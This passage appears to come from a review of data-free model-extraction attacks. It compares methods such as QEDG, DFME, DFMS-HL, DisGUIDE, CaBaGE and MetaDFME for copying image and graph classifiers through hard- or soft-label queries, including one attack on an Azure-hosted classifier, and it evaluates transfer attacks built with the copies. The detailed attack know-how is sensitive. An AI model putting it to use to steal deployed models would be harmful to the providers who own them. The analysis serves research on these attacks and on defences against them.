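Pei and colleagues' method, Query Efficient Data Generation (QEDG), uses hard labels and searches for the copy's boundary. As in IDEAL, a generator makes images with the help of the copy alone, and the target then labels each image once. The generator's loss has three parts:

L = L_class + α · L_harmony + β · L_diversity

The classification loss L_class is low for images that the copy assigns to a chosen class. The harmony loss is the variance of the copy's outputs across the classes, which is lowest when the outputs are equal. These two losses conflict, so minimising them together favours images near the boundary, on the chosen class's side. The diversity loss is lower when images differ from others in the same class. Pei and colleagues set the weights α to 5 and β to 0.7 so that no loss dominates.

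The diversity loss is necessary because the harmony loss, like BAM's selection rule, favours points where many classes meet. With ten classes, the variance of the copy's predicted probabilities is 0.09 if one class gets all the probability, 0.04 if two classes split it evenly, and zero only if all ten are equally likely. Without the diversity loss, the generator would concentrate its images where all ten classes meet and produce few near the boundaries between pairs of classes.

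QEDG also gets more training out of each answer. If the copy and the target agree on an image, the copier flips or rotates it and trains on the altered version with the same label, without another query. If they disagree, the copier trains on the original image with five times the normal weight. The copier stores all queried images and their labels and trains on them again in later rounds, so that new training doesn't erase what the copy learned from them.

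Reusing labels is risky near a boundary, where a small change can move an image into another class. Pei and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that the target's label usually stayed the same after a change if the two models had agreed on the original image. They think this is because such images lie farther from the target's boundary. If so, the extra examples come mainly from images farther from the boundary, and QEDG trains on a mixture of boundary and interior points.

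Pei and colleagues tested the method on five datasets and compared it with five earlier methods. The table lists the most accurate earlier method in each case. DFTA is another method in which the generator and the copy work together instead of competing. DFME is Truong and colleagues' method.

| Task | QEDG queries | QEDG accuracy | QEDG consistency | Best earlier method | Its queries | Its accuracy |
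|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5,000 | 80.24% | 78.03% | DFTA | 20,000 | 64.42% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5,000 | 54.95% | 50.86% | DFTA | 20,000 | 46.95% |
| SVHN | 30,000 | 66.58% | 62.35% | IDEAL | 50,000 | 60.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 43.86% | 39.45% | DFTA | 50,000 | 39.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200,000 | 22.32% | 23.60% | DFME | 2 million | 20.17% |

The consistency figures appear to be Cohen's kappa, which Pei and colleagues use to exclude chance agreement. One of the weakest copies in their MNIST experiment had 11.62% accuracy and a consistency of 1.14%. Its raw agreement with an accurate ten-class target would have been around 11%, so the figures must include a correction. Assuming equally common classes, the QEDG copy's consistency of 39.45% on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a raw fidelity of about 45.5%. The figures need this conversion before they can be compared with fidelity from other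 papers.

QEDG beat the earlier methods on every dataset with fewer queries, but those methods did surprisingly badly. IDEAL's copy of an MNIST classifier reached 58.82% with 20,000 queries in this comparison, although Zhang and colleagues had reported 96.32% with 25,000. The two papers used different architectures for the targets and copies, which may account for much of the gap. The comparison may therefore not hold for other networks.

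Pei and colleagues also attacked a classifier on Microsoft's Azure service. They uploaded MNIST to train it, so they knew the task, but Azure didn't reveal the network's architecture or parameters. With 20,000 queries, QEDG produced a copy about as accurate as the one DFTA produced with 100,000. This shows that the method works through a commercial interface, at least for digits. Zhang and colleagues had already reached over 98% accuracy on the same service with 10,000 queries, so the result doesn't establish that QEDG outperforms IDEAL.

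The experiments in which Pei and colleagues switched off parts of the method are the best test of the boundary argument, and they give it little support. All these figures are for CIFAR-10:

| Parts in use | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Harmony | 23.1% |
| Label reuse | 31.9% |
| Diversity | 40.8% |
| Harmony and label reuse | 31.2% |
| Harmony and diversity | 38.8% |
| Diversity and label reuse | 41.9% |
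| All three | 43.8% |

Diversity accounts for most of the accuracy. Adding the harmony loss to diversity lowered accuracy by two points, while adding it to diversity and label reuse raised accuracy by about two points. Differences this small could easily come from randomness in training. Pei and colleagues attribute the poor result for harmony alone to the crowding around junctions.

The number of disagreements that queries find between the copy and the target is a poor measure of how much the copy learns about real images. The copy is most likely to disagree with the target where ten classes meet. If its predictions there were unrelated to the target's, nine in ten queries would expose a disagreement. Yet drawing samples toward these junctions gave the least accurate copy.

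### High-entropy examples and copying robustness

For some targets, the position of the boundary is valuable in itself. A provider can use adversarial training to keep the boundary away from real images, so that small changes to an image rarely alter its label. This takes much more computation than ordinary training. A copy may label ordinary images correctly but lack this robustness because its boundary is much closer to them.

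Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, try to copy both accuracy and robustness. Their copier first generates confident images, much as in IDEAL, and stores them. Before each query, the copier takes a stored image, alters it by cropping, rotating or adding noise, and then moves it toward the copy's boundary in ten steps:

x ← x + 0.03 · sign(∇H(x))

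Here H is the entropy of the copy's probabilities, and ∇H measures how each pixel affects it. Each step changes every pixel by 0.03 in the direction that makes the copy less certain. Yuan and colleagues call the result a high-entropy example. The target then returns a hard label for it.

An earlier method moved "uncertain examples" toward equal probabilities for all classes. Yuan and colleagues compared these with high-entropy examples, using points in a plane with four classes. The uncertain examples gathered where all the regions met, while the high-entropy examples spread out along the boundaries.

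The reason is less obvious than it looks, because entropy is also highest when all classes are equally likely. The earlier method minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another. As Yuan and colleagues write it, the divergence between the copy's probabilities p and the uniform list u of K classes is

KL(p‖u) = log K − H(p)

so minimising it would be exactly the same as maximising entropy. Their code probably computes the divergence in the other order, KL(u‖p), which grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero. That version pulls strongly toward every class, however unlikely. Entropy hardly responds to classes with very small probabilities, so an image between cat and dog can stay there.

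Yuan and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 target with adversarial training. They measured robustness as accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with each pixel changed by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 82.57% | 47.91% |
| Copy from high-entropy examples | 77.86% | 39.51% |
| Copy from uncertain examples | 74.24% | 34.41% |
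| Copy from images altered to fool the copy | 67.78% | 27.89% |
| Copy with its own adversarial training | 36.15% | 11.43% |

All four copies used the same process to generate the stored images, so this comparison is fairer than most. On CIFAR-100, the copy reached 51.94% accuracy on ordinary images and 19.30% under attack, while the target reached 56.76% on ordinary images.

The table shows which way of approaching the boundary works best, but not how much accuracy the move toward the boundary adds, because it doesn't include a copy trained in the ordinary way on the stored images. The method also needs 38.4 million queries. With half as many, accuracy on ordinary images fell to between 73.8% and 75.8%, depending on which setting was reduced. In Pei and colleagues' comparison, the same method got only 34.82% on CIFAR-10 with a million queries, so it seems to suit a copier who can make a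 large number of queries.

### Transfer attacks

A transfer attack should work better when the copy's boundary is accurate, because an altered image has to cross the target's boundary and not only the copy's. Biton Dor and Mirsky altered test images in ten steps, changing each pixel by at most 30 brightness levels out of 255. Images made with BAM's copies fooled the target 82% of the time on average, compared with 60% for Black-Box Ripper, the next best method.

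BAM's advantage over Black-Box Ripper varied widely between tasks. BAM's rate was 87.6% on Fashion-MNIST, against 44% for Black-Box Ripper, and 68.7% on the monkeys, against 49.7%. On CIFAR-10, Black-Box Ripper already reached 86.6%, which left little room for improvement, and BAM reached 90.4%.

Some of these successes don't require a good copy. In Pei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, an earlier method, DaST, produced a copy with 11.92% accuracy, barely better than guessing. With changes of up to 32 brightness levels allowed, images made with this copy still fooled the target 47% of the time with a many-step attack and 59% with a single-step attack. The QEDG copy's rate with the many-step attack was 78.64%, almost the same as DFTA's 78.16%. Changes this large can evidently push an image out of its class even if they are poorly aimed.

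Attacks that aim for a particular wrong class separate good copies from bad ones more clearly. The many-step attack succeeded 10.56% of the time with DaST's copy and 31.33% with QEDG's. But it succeeded 30.83% of the time with IDEAL's copy, so even on this test QEDG's boundary search has only a small advantage in success rate, though QEDG used fewer queries.

The choice of copying method made more difference against robust targets, which are harder to attack. Yuan and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 target with changes of up to 8 brightness levels. Even an attacker with the target's parameters succeeded only 31.25% of the time. Attacks using the copy trained on high-entropy examples succeeded 24.59% of the time, compared with 14.52% for DFMS-HL and 9.06% for the method of Truong and colleagues. Using a robust model trained on the target's own data gave a similar rate, 24.33%.

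### Near-boundary and confident samples compared

Biton Dor and Mirsky tested the choice of direction by reversing BAM's selection rule, so that the search kept the inputs with the highest top probability. They also tried a transfer set that took half its samples from each search. The table gives the copy's accuracy, with the success rate of transfer attacks in brackets. Each task used practically the same number of queries in all three rows.

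| Samples | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Monkey species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the boundary | 86.3% (87.6%) | 74.6% (90.4%) | 73.5% (68.7%) |
| Confident | 73.9% (74.6%) | 73.7% (88.9%) | 68.3% (48.2%) |
| Half of each | 83.2% (90.7%) | 74.4% (88.1%) | 60.7% (43.6%) |

Near-boundary samples gave higher accuracy on all three tasks. The gain was 12 points on Fashion-MNIST, 5 on the monkey images and 1 on CIFAR-10. Biton Dor and Mirsky give a margin of error of about one point for their CIFAR-10 results, so the gain there may be due to chance.

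Even the large gain may not come only from sampling near the boundary. The reversed search has nothing to keep the classes balanced, and it can produce mostly variants of a few images that the target classifies with very high confidence. The boundary search avoids some of this, because a point between two classes has neighbours in both. Soft labels also give the boundary search an advantage, because they are more informative near the boundary than deep inside a class. This second advantage disappears with hard labels, so the experiment is weak evidence for hard-label methods like QEDG.

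High-confidence samples produced the better copy in the first few generations. Biton Dor and Mirsky suggest that a few such samples are enough to give a simple picture of the classifier, whereas tracing a boundary takes many samples. Research on active learning supports this. In *Active Learning on a Budget*, Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) argue that a learner should choose typical examples when it has few labels and unusual ones when it has many.

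They illustrate this with a model in which 80% of inputs are easy and 20% are hard. If the learner has m₁ easy and m₂ hard examples, the overall error is

0.8 · exp(−m₁) + 0.2 · exp(−0.1 · m₂)

At first, adding easy examples reduces the error 40 times as fast as adding hard ones, but the benefit of easy examples runs out much sooner. If the learner has been sampling at random, the two become equally useful when m₁ + m₂ reaches about 4.7 in the model's arbitrary units, and after that hard ones help more.

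The parallel with copying is imperfect. Hacohen and colleagues' learner has a large collection of real images and finds typical ones by looking for dense groups. A copier without data can only look for images that a model classifies confidently, and these may be nothing like a typical real image. Hacohen and colleagues' other explanation, that a network trained on few labels judges its own uncertainty badly, applies more directly. A copier who searches for the copy's boundary too early relies on uncertainty estimates that are still poor.

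These results favour starting with varied, confidently classified images and moving toward the boundary once the copy is reasonably accurate. Yuan and colleagues instead start every query from a confidently classified image and then move it toward the boundary. None of these experiments compared a gradual switch with either direction alone at the same number of queries.

The evidence for simply mixing the two kinds is weaker. In the BAM experiment, the equal mixture never produced the most accurate copy. Using both full sets, which doubled the number of queries, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 76.5%, a gain Biton Dor and Mirsky attribute mainly to the extra data. On the other two tasks, the copies were still less accurate than those trained on boundary samples alone.

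Mixing may help transfer attacks more, because the attacker starts from real images and follows the copy's gradients to the boundary. If the copy has trained only near the boundary, its gradients elsewhere may be wrong. With too few samples, it may also place boundaries in regions that the target assigns to one class with high confidence. On Fashion-MNIST, the equal mixture raised the success rate of attacks from 87.6% to 90.7%, but it lowered the rate on the other two tasks.

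### Boundary samples for graphs and tables

Nimase and colleagues compared the directions for graph networks, which classify structures such as molecules, where atoms are nodes and bonds are edges. The target returns a hard label and marks the part of the graph that most influenced it. The attack starts with a fifth of the same dataset, so the copier does have some data.

Ordinary bisection doesn't work on graphs, because many different graphs lie halfway between any two. The copier instead looks for pairs of nearly identical graphs with different labels. If removing a single edge doesn't change the label, the copier makes random changes to the rest of the graph and checks how often flipping a given edge changes the label. This is the graph version of a zeroth-order gradient estimate. The marked part of the graph limits how many edges the copier has to test.

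To compare sampling strategies, they trained copies on sets of equal size and measured fidelity on test graphs divided equally between the two classes:

| Dataset | Random graphs | Non-boundary graphs | Boundary pairs | Half boundary, half random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 88.8% | 71.6% | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| MUTAG | 86.4% | 81.8% | 95.5% | 100% |
| NCI1 | 95.0% | 91.1% | 94.1% | 95.3% |
| PTC_FM | 57.1% | 71.4% | 82.1% | 71.4% |
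| Tox21_AhR | 50.0% | 50.0% | 89.3% | 75.0% |

Boundary pairs beat non-boundary graphs every time, and the mixture was best on three of the five datasets. But random graphs beat boundary pairs on AIDS and NCI1. Judging by the percentages, the test sets for MUTAG, PTC_FM and Tox21_AhR appear to contain only 22 to 28 graphs, so one graph changes the score by about four points.

Class balance probably explains much of the largest gain, on Tox21_AhR. A copy that always predicted the same class would get a fidelity of 50%. Every boundary pair includes one graph from each class, which keeps the copy from learning to predict only one, whereas a random selection may be unbalanced. The comparison also matches only the size of the training sets, so it doesn't count the queries used to find the pairs.

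*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an attack on classifiers for tables of data, likewise combines the two aims. It first generates varied queries from a few real examples, then bisects between inputs with different labels. For tables with continuous values, fidelity was 7 points higher than with an earlier attack that relied on the provider's explanations. The method also chooses test values in a new way, so the gain isn't due to bisection alone, and Magara and colleagues don't claim that it extends to neural networks or attacks without data.

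The amount of random coverage a copier needs may depend on the number of classes. With two classes, every boundary pair helps locate the same boundary, but C classes can have up to C(C − 1)/2 boundaries between pairs of classes, which is 45 for ten classes and 4,950 for a hundred. On a dataset of drawn letters with 15 classes, Nimase and colleagues' mixture reached 72.3% fidelity with one type of explanation, compared with 63.0% for boundary pairs alone and 68.6% for random graphs. With another type of explanation, boundary pairs alone did slightly better than the mixture, 69.9% to 69.4%.

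## Training a generator to find disagreement

ZSDB3KD and BAM improve their samples one at a time, so queries used to improve one image do little to improve the next, whereas training a generator changes every later image. IDEAL and QEDG also use generators, but they choose images by the copy's confidence or uncertainty, which is only a rough guide to where the target disagrees with the copy. Truong and colleagues' *Data-Free Model Extraction* (DFME) trains the generator directly to find images on which the two models disagree.

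### One round of DFME

For a target f, a copy g and a generator h, the objective is

min_g max_h E_z [ L( f(h(z)), g(h(z)) ) ]

Here z is a list of random numbers, h(z) is the image the generator makes from it, L measures how much the two models' outputs differ, and E_z is the average over many random z. The copier adjusts the generator to increase the average difference and adjusts the copy to reduce it.

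DFME's training setup resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. A GAN's generator is trained to match a fixed collection of images, but DFME's has no fixed target because the images on which the copy and the original classifier disagree change whenever the copy improves.

One round goes as follows:

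1. The copier draws 256 lists of random numbers, and the generator turns each into an image.
2. The target and the copy both classify the images, and the copier calculates how far apart their outputs are.
3. The copier estimates how each image would have to change to increase the difference, and adjusts the generator's parameters to make such images.
4. The updated generator makes 256 new images from new random numbers. The target labels them, and the copier adjusts the copy to match the target more closely.
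5. The copier repeats step 4 four more times and then starts the next round.

The copier updates the copy more often than it updates the generator, because difficult images help only if the copy has time to learn from them. Truong and colleagues saw no resemblance between the generated images and real ones, even late in the attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier.

### Estimating a gradient through the target

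Step 3 is the hard part. To adjust the generator's parameters θ, the copier needs the gradient of L with respect to θ. The chain rule splits it into two factors:

∇_θ L = (∂x/∂θ)ᵀ ∇ₓL

The first factor describes how the image x depends on the generator's parameters, and the copier can calculate it exactly. The second describes how L depends on the image. The copier would have to trace the image's effect through the target's hidden layers to calculate this factor.

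Truong and colleagues therefore use a zeroth-order estimate for the second factor. They change the image slightly in m random directions uᵢ, query the target again each time, and compute

∇ₓL ≈ (1/m) Σᵢ d · [L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x)]/ε · uᵢ

where d is the number of input values and ε is 0.001. They then carry this estimate back through the generator in the usual way. Estimating the gradient for the image is much easier than for the generator directly, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and a generator can have millions of parameters. They make the small changes just before the generator's last operation, which squeezes all values into the range from −1 to 1, so the altered images never leave the range that the target accepts.

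Each image in a generator update costs m + 1 queries, one for the image itself and one for each altered version. With five copy updates per generator update, the share of queries that directly train the copy is

r = 5 / (5 + m + 1)

This is 71% for m = 1 and 31% for m = 10. At m = 1, a round takes 7 × 256 = 1,792 queries, so a budget of 20 million queries allows about 11,000 rounds.

An estimate from one random direction is very poor. By a standard calculation, it is typically about 89° from the true gradient for a CIFAR-10 image. But the formula reverses the direction if the loss falls along it, so the estimate stays within 90° of the true gradient. When Truong and colleagues flipped the sign of the estimate at random, the copy never exceeded 20% accuracy. With correct signs, the errors presumably average out over many images and rounds.

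Using more directions did not reduce the total number of queries needed. The copy took about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with either one or three directions, 16.3 million with five, 13.8 million with eight and 20 million with ten. Eight directions needed fewer queries than five, which suggests that chance plays a part, but there is no sign that a better estimate justifies the extra queries.

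### Comparing logits instead of probabilities

The choice of L matters more than the quality of the gradient. The usual choice in distillation is the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities. Truong and colleagues instead add up the absolute differences between the target's logits vᵢ and the copy's logits sᵢ:

L(x) = Σᵢ |vᵢ − sᵢ|

The difference shows when the copy is already close to the target. Let pᵢ be the target's probabilities and qᵢ the copy's, with pᵢ = qᵢ(1 + δᵢ). For small δᵢ, the two gradients are

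KL divergence: Σᵢ δᵢ (∇ₓpᵢ − ∇ₓqᵢ)

absolute difference: Σᵢ sign(vᵢ − sᵢ) (∇ₓvᵢ − ∇ₓsᵢ)

If the relative error δᵢ shrinks from 10% to 1%, the class counts a tenth as much in the first sum but the same in the second. With KL divergence, the generator therefore gets less guidance as the copy improves. The absolute difference doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the terms in brackets also shrink if the two models start to respond alike to changes in the image. Truong and colleagues present the argument as a hypothesis, not a full proof, but when they measured the gradients during training, those of the KL divergence shrank faster than those of the absolute difference.

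The target returns probabilities, so the copier has to recover the logits first. The logarithm of a probability equals the logit plus a constant that is the same for all classes but differs between images. To remove it, the copier subtracts the average over the K classes:

vᵢ ≈ log pᵢ − (1/K) Σⱼ log pⱼ

For the point (3, 2) in the three-class example on the plane, the formula gives 1, 0 and −1, while the true logits are 3, 2 and 1. The differences between the logits are right, but each logit is too low by 2 because the formula assumes that the logits average zero. This shift matters because the absolute difference compares each logit individually. For three trained networks, Truong and colleagues found averages within 0.00002 of zero, so the recovered logits were nearly exact. Without subtracting the mean log-probability, the recovered logits were off by about 4 to 5 on average, which made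 the copy harder to train.

### Results and the comparison with MAZE

Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi developed a similar method, MAZE, at about the same time. It also trains a generator with zeroth-order estimates, but uses KL divergence and a different optimiser. The table gives the accuracy of copies in Truong and colleagues' experiments, with soft labels throughout.

| Model | SVHN, 2 million queries | CIFAR-10, 20 million queries |
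|---|---|---|
| Target | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| DFME | 95.2% | 88.1% |
| DFME with KL divergence | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| DFME with uncorrected log-probabilities | 94.4% | 73.2% |
| MAZE, as reproduced by Truong and colleagues | 91.1% | 45.6% |

DFME's copies reached 99% of the target's accuracy on SVHN and 92% on CIFAR-10, or 94% with 30 million queries. The CIFAR-10 result is more impressive, because a copy trained on random noise queries already reaches 84.1% accuracy on SVHN but only 10% on CIFAR-10. When DFME used KL divergence as the loss, its generator hardly improved on random noise for SVHN.

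The MAZE figures are weak evidence of how well MAZE performs. Its developers reported a higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 but declined to share their code, and Truong and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result by working from the paper. KL divergence alone can't explain the 45.6%, since DFME reached 76.7% with it. Sanyal and colleagues nevertheless list 45.6% as MAZE's accuracy. MAZE's developers also reported that it failed to learn on CIFAR-10 with very few random directions, whereas DFME works with one.

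### Hard labels and drawn shapes

The zeroth-order estimate fails with hard labels. A change of 0.001 almost never moves an image into another class, so the target returns the same label, which gives no information about the gradient's direction. When Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023) adapted DFME to hard labels in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, DFME's CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 88.10% to 68.40%.

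The copier can calculate gradients through the copy instead, but can't simply replace the target with the copy in DFME's objective, because the disagreement would then always be zero. For DFMS-HL, Sanyal and colleagues therefore dropped disagreement as the generator's goal. They train the generator to make images that a discriminator classifies as coming from a given collection and that the copy assigns evenly across the classes. To balance the classes, they use the same kind of term as IDEAL, and only this term uses the copy's gradients.

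The collection can consist of computer-generated drawings. Sanyal and colleagues used a program that placed 50 triangles, rectangles, circles and ellipses at random on a plain background, blurred the picture and shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels. They made 50,000 of these images and trained a GAN on them before the main attack. The copier then needs 100,000 queries to train two early versions of the copy, one to guide the generator and one to start the main loop, which alternates between training the generator and training the copy. Training the generator takes no queries.

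With 8 million hard-label queries, the copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 84.51% accuracy, compared with the target's 95.59%. A version trained with soft labels and DFME's loss reached 91.24% after 20 million queries. With KL divergence instead of that loss, it reached 88.40%, which supports Truong and colleagues' choice. On CIFAR-100, a copy trained on drawn shapes with 10 million hard labels reached 43.56%, compared with the target's 78.52%.

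DFMS-HL assumes that the copy sorts images into classes roughly as the target does, since otherwise balancing the copy's predictions wouldn't balance the target's. It also assumes that the drawings contain patterns relevant to the target's task, and accuracy depends heavily on this. The copy reached 80.34% accuracy with large shapes alone, 56.30% with small ones alone, and 85.92% with both. In another experiment, with a weaker target, accuracy dropped from 67.03% to 57.06% when Sanyal and colleagues stopped updating the discriminator, and the images degenerated. Photographs work better than drawings if they are varied enough. With 40 CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to CIFAR-10, the copy reached 92.06%, but with photographs of house numbers it reached only 84.83%, about the same as with drawn shapes.

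Beetham and colleagues argue that a method that uses even drawn shapes is not truly data-free. The drawings do contain information that random numbers lack, such as that images have edges and that objects cover one another. But someone copying an image classifier can make such drawings in minutes, whatever the classifier, so the objection matters little in practice.

### Disagreement between two copies

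With a second copy, the copier can keep disagreement as the generator's goal without querying the target to train the generator. The copier trains both copies on the same images and labels but starts them from different random weights. The generator then learns to make images on which the copies disagree. If they predict different classes, at least one of them must differ from the target. Beetham and colleagues' Dual Student method (2023) and Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues' *DisGUIDE* (2023) both use this idea. Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues tested theirs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

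Beetham and colleagues express this with the triangle inequality. For copies g₁ and g₂,

‖g₁(x) − g₂(x)‖ ≤ ‖g₁(x) − f(x)‖ + ‖g₂(x) − f(x)‖

If the copies' outputs are 0.6 apart, their distances from the target add up to at least 0.6, so one of them is off by at least 0.3. But copies that agree aren't necessarily accurate, because both can make the same mistake. Training then doesn't push the generator toward the inputs where they make it. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge this risk but didn't observe it in their experiments. The method therefore assumes that random differences between the copies are enough to make their mistakes differ.

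Beetham and colleagues tested the substitution by comparing the generator's gradients with those computed with full access to the target. With both soft and hard labels, the gradients from two copies were closer to these than DFME's estimates were. Leaving out the generator's queries also means that each round uses only five sevenths as many queries as DFME. With soft labels, the Dual Student method needed 6.43 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 11.56 million for DFME.

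DisGUIDE measures disagreement by the standard deviation of the copies' probabilities for each class, which for two copies is proportional to the absolute difference. It adds the balance term from DFMS-HL, and also experience replay, which MAZE had used. The copier stores up to a million labelled images and, after each new batch, trains the copies on three batches from the store. Rosenthal and colleagues also turn an eighth of the generated images grey, because Sanyal and colleagues had found that grey drawings spread more evenly over the classes. With hard labels, this raised accuracy from 85.54% to 87.93%.

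The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 targets with about 95.5% accuracy and CIFAR-100 targets with about 78%. The hard-label figures for DFME come from Beetham and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10, soft labels | CIFAR-10, hard labels | CIFAR-100, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 88.10% (20 million queries) | 68.40% (20 million) | 6.91% (20 million) |
| DFMS with drawn shapes | 91.24% (20 million) | 84.51% (8 million) | 43.56% (10 million) |
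| Dual Student | 91.34% (20 million) | 78.72% (20 million) | 9.77% (20 million) |
| DisGUIDE | 94.02% (20 million) | 87.93% (8 million) | 62.04% (10 million) |

Rosenthal and colleagues' DisGUIDE needed 3.13 million soft-label queries to match DFME's accuracy of 88.10%, and 4.02 million hard-label queries to match DFMS-HL's 84.51%. Part of its lead may come from averaging the predictions of two copies, as Beetham and colleagues also do, because DFME and DFMS-HL each produce only one.

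Disagreement alone can't explain DisGUIDE's success on CIFAR-100. The Dual Student method uses nearly the same disagreement signal and twice as many queries, but its copy reached only 9.77% accuracy. Beetham and colleagues attribute Dual Student's weakness on CIFAR-100 to its lack of a way to balance the classes. DisGUIDE's balance term and replay probably account for most of the difference.

The two approaches can also be combined. Beetham and colleagues took a finished DFMS-HL copy with 79.61% accuracy, added a second copy and a generator, and trained for another million queries. Accuracy rose to 85.06%.

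Copies trained on disagreements are also useful for transfer attacks. Beetham and colleagues used a many-step attack that could change pixels by at most 3 brightness levels out of 255. Images made with a soft-label Dual Student copy fooled the CIFAR-10 target 91.04% of the time, compared with 83.59% for DFME and 55.01% for a network trained on the original data without querying the target. With hard labels, the Dual Student rate fell to 62.21%. Querying the target millions of times evidently aligns a copy's gradients with the target's better than training on the same data.

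### Repeated images and neglected classes

A generator can score well on any of these objectives by producing only a few types of image. In *SCME*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran 10,000 images from an earlier generator, EBFA, through a CIFAR-10 classifier, which labeled most of them as deer. Balancing the classes doesn't fully solve this problem, because a generator could still repeat one image for each class.

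SCME therefore also rewards variety within a class. The copier takes the features zᵢ that the copy computes for each image in a batch, and adds a loss that grows with their similarity:

L_intra = log Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ))

Before querying the target, the copier blends random pairs of generated images pixel by pixel, a technique called Mixup. The blends are meant to lie closer to the target's decision boundary. Liu and colleagues measured the gap between the target's two highest probabilities over 10,000 images and found that blending only reduced the average from 0.95 to 0.87, so the target remained confident about most of the images.

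Liu and colleagues mainly measured transfer attacks. With 100,000 hard-label queries, a many-step attack using SCME's copy fooled a CIFAR-10 target 91.33% of the time, compared with 84.32% for EBFA. On MNIST, with 20,000 queries, the rates were 78.47% and 52.73%. But when the attack aimed for a particular wrong digit, SCME succeeded only about 10% of the time, which is no better than chance. An attacker can use the copy to make the target misclassify an image, but the copy gives little indication of which wrong class the target will choose.

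CaBaGE, by Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues (2024), extends DisGUIDE with three remedies:

- Eight generators each make an eighth of every batch. If one of them neglects a class, the others can make up for it.
- The copier generates 1,000 images, sorts them by the class that the copies predict, and sends the target only 250. These are as evenly spread over the classes as possible, with preference for images on which the copies disagree most. Sorting takes no queries.
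- The store of past images has a separate compartment for each class, and tends to keep the images that the copies find hardest.

CaBaGE also doesn't assume that the copier knows the number of classes. Whenever the target returns a label for the first time, the copier adds an output to both copies and a compartment to the store. Beetham and colleagues had already tried copying without knowing the number of classes on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell only from 78.72% to 74.95%, although Rosenthal and colleagues present the idea as new. The copier can't discover a class that the target never assigns to a generated image, so the copies will never predict that class.

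When the attacker didn't know the number of classes, CaBaGE's copies reached 89.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 8 million hard labels and 64.45% on CIFAR-100 with 10 million. DisGUIDE reached 87.93% and 58.72% on the same types of target. With soft labels, CaBaGE's CIFAR-100 copy reached 75.96%, close to the target's 77.52%, but its fidelity was 89.56%, so it differed from the target on about one image in ten. It needed 2.43 million queries to match the 69.47% accuracy that DisGUIDE reached with 10 million.

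The remedies matter most when queries are scarce. With 25,000 hard labels from a simple fully connected MNIST classifier, DisGUIDE's copy scored 11.35% in every run, exactly the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, so it evidently labelled every digit as a 1. Training four times as much on stored images didn't help, but dividing the store by class raised accuracy to 48.58%, and all three remedies together gave 54.94%. For another network, AlexNet, the extra training on stored images helped most, raising DisGUIDE's accuracy from 18.11% to 74.10%. CaBaGE's additions raised it further to 86.08%.

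Rosenthal and colleagues compared CaBaGE with this improved DisGUIDE in 13 settings. CaBaGE did significantly better in ten and significantly worse in one, an SVHN classifier, where it reached 84.14% accuracy compared with 88.37% for DisGUIDE. With 250,000 hard labels, even CaBaGE reached only 26% to 33% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

They also found that IDEAL's published code undercounts queries. It sends flipped versions of the generated images to the target, and for CIFAR shifted ones too, but counts all versions of an image as one query. The true number is about twice the reported one for most datasets and up to 162 times for CIFAR-10. When Rosenthal and colleagues removed the altered versions, IDEAL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250,000 queries was 25.50%, compared with the 65.61% its developers had reported for an equally accurate target. On MNIST, it was 86.40% instead of 96.32%. This correction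 may understate IDEAL's accuracy, because a copier could still train on altered images and reuse the original label. Even so, IDEAL's apparent advantage in queries over methods such as ZSDB3KD is much less certain than its developers' figures suggest.

### Accuracy that rises and falls

Each update to the generator changes the images that the copy trains on, and the copy can forget what it learned from earlier ones. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) reports a run of DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10 in which the copy was 51.43% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. Researchers can use test images to find the most accurate version, but a copier without real data has no such images to test with.

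The number of copy updates per generator update also affects accuracy. In the Dual Student method, five copy updates gave 91.34% on CIFAR-10, while one gave 66.59% and ten gave 76.05%. The copies can't keep up with the generator if they are updated too rarely, and they probably get too little new data if they are updated too often.

Nguyen and colleagues' method, MetaDFME, keeps a base generator that changes slowly. In each round, the copier makes a temporary version of it, trains this version for two steps to find disagreements between the current copies, and uses it to make the queries. The copier then moves the base generator's parameters θ only part of the way toward the temporary version's parameters θ̂:

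θ ← θ + ε(θ̂ − θ)

The next round starts from the new base. The base is supposed to learn what useful images have in common across rounds, while the temporary version adapts it to the current copies.

With 10 million hard labels, MetaDFME reached 85.24% on CIFAR-10 and 56.42% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.82% and 50.21% for DisGUIDE. The advantage was largest early on. In the second quarter of the CIFAR-10 attack, MetaDFME's copy averaged 76.37% and DisGUIDE's 61.20%. In the last quarter, the averages were 82.95% and 80.94%, each taken over about 49 measurements, with margins of error of 0.35 and 0.73 points. If Nguyen and colleagues calculated these margins in the standard way, single measurements typically varied by about 1.3 points for MetaDFME and 2.6 for DisGUIDE, so the result still depends partly on when the attack stops.

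DisGUIDE did worse here than in its developers' experiments, which gave 87.93% with fewer queries. One reason may be that those experiments scaled the target's inputs to the same range as the generator's images. Nguyen and colleagues didn't do this, because someone copying a classifier would rarely know the exact range.

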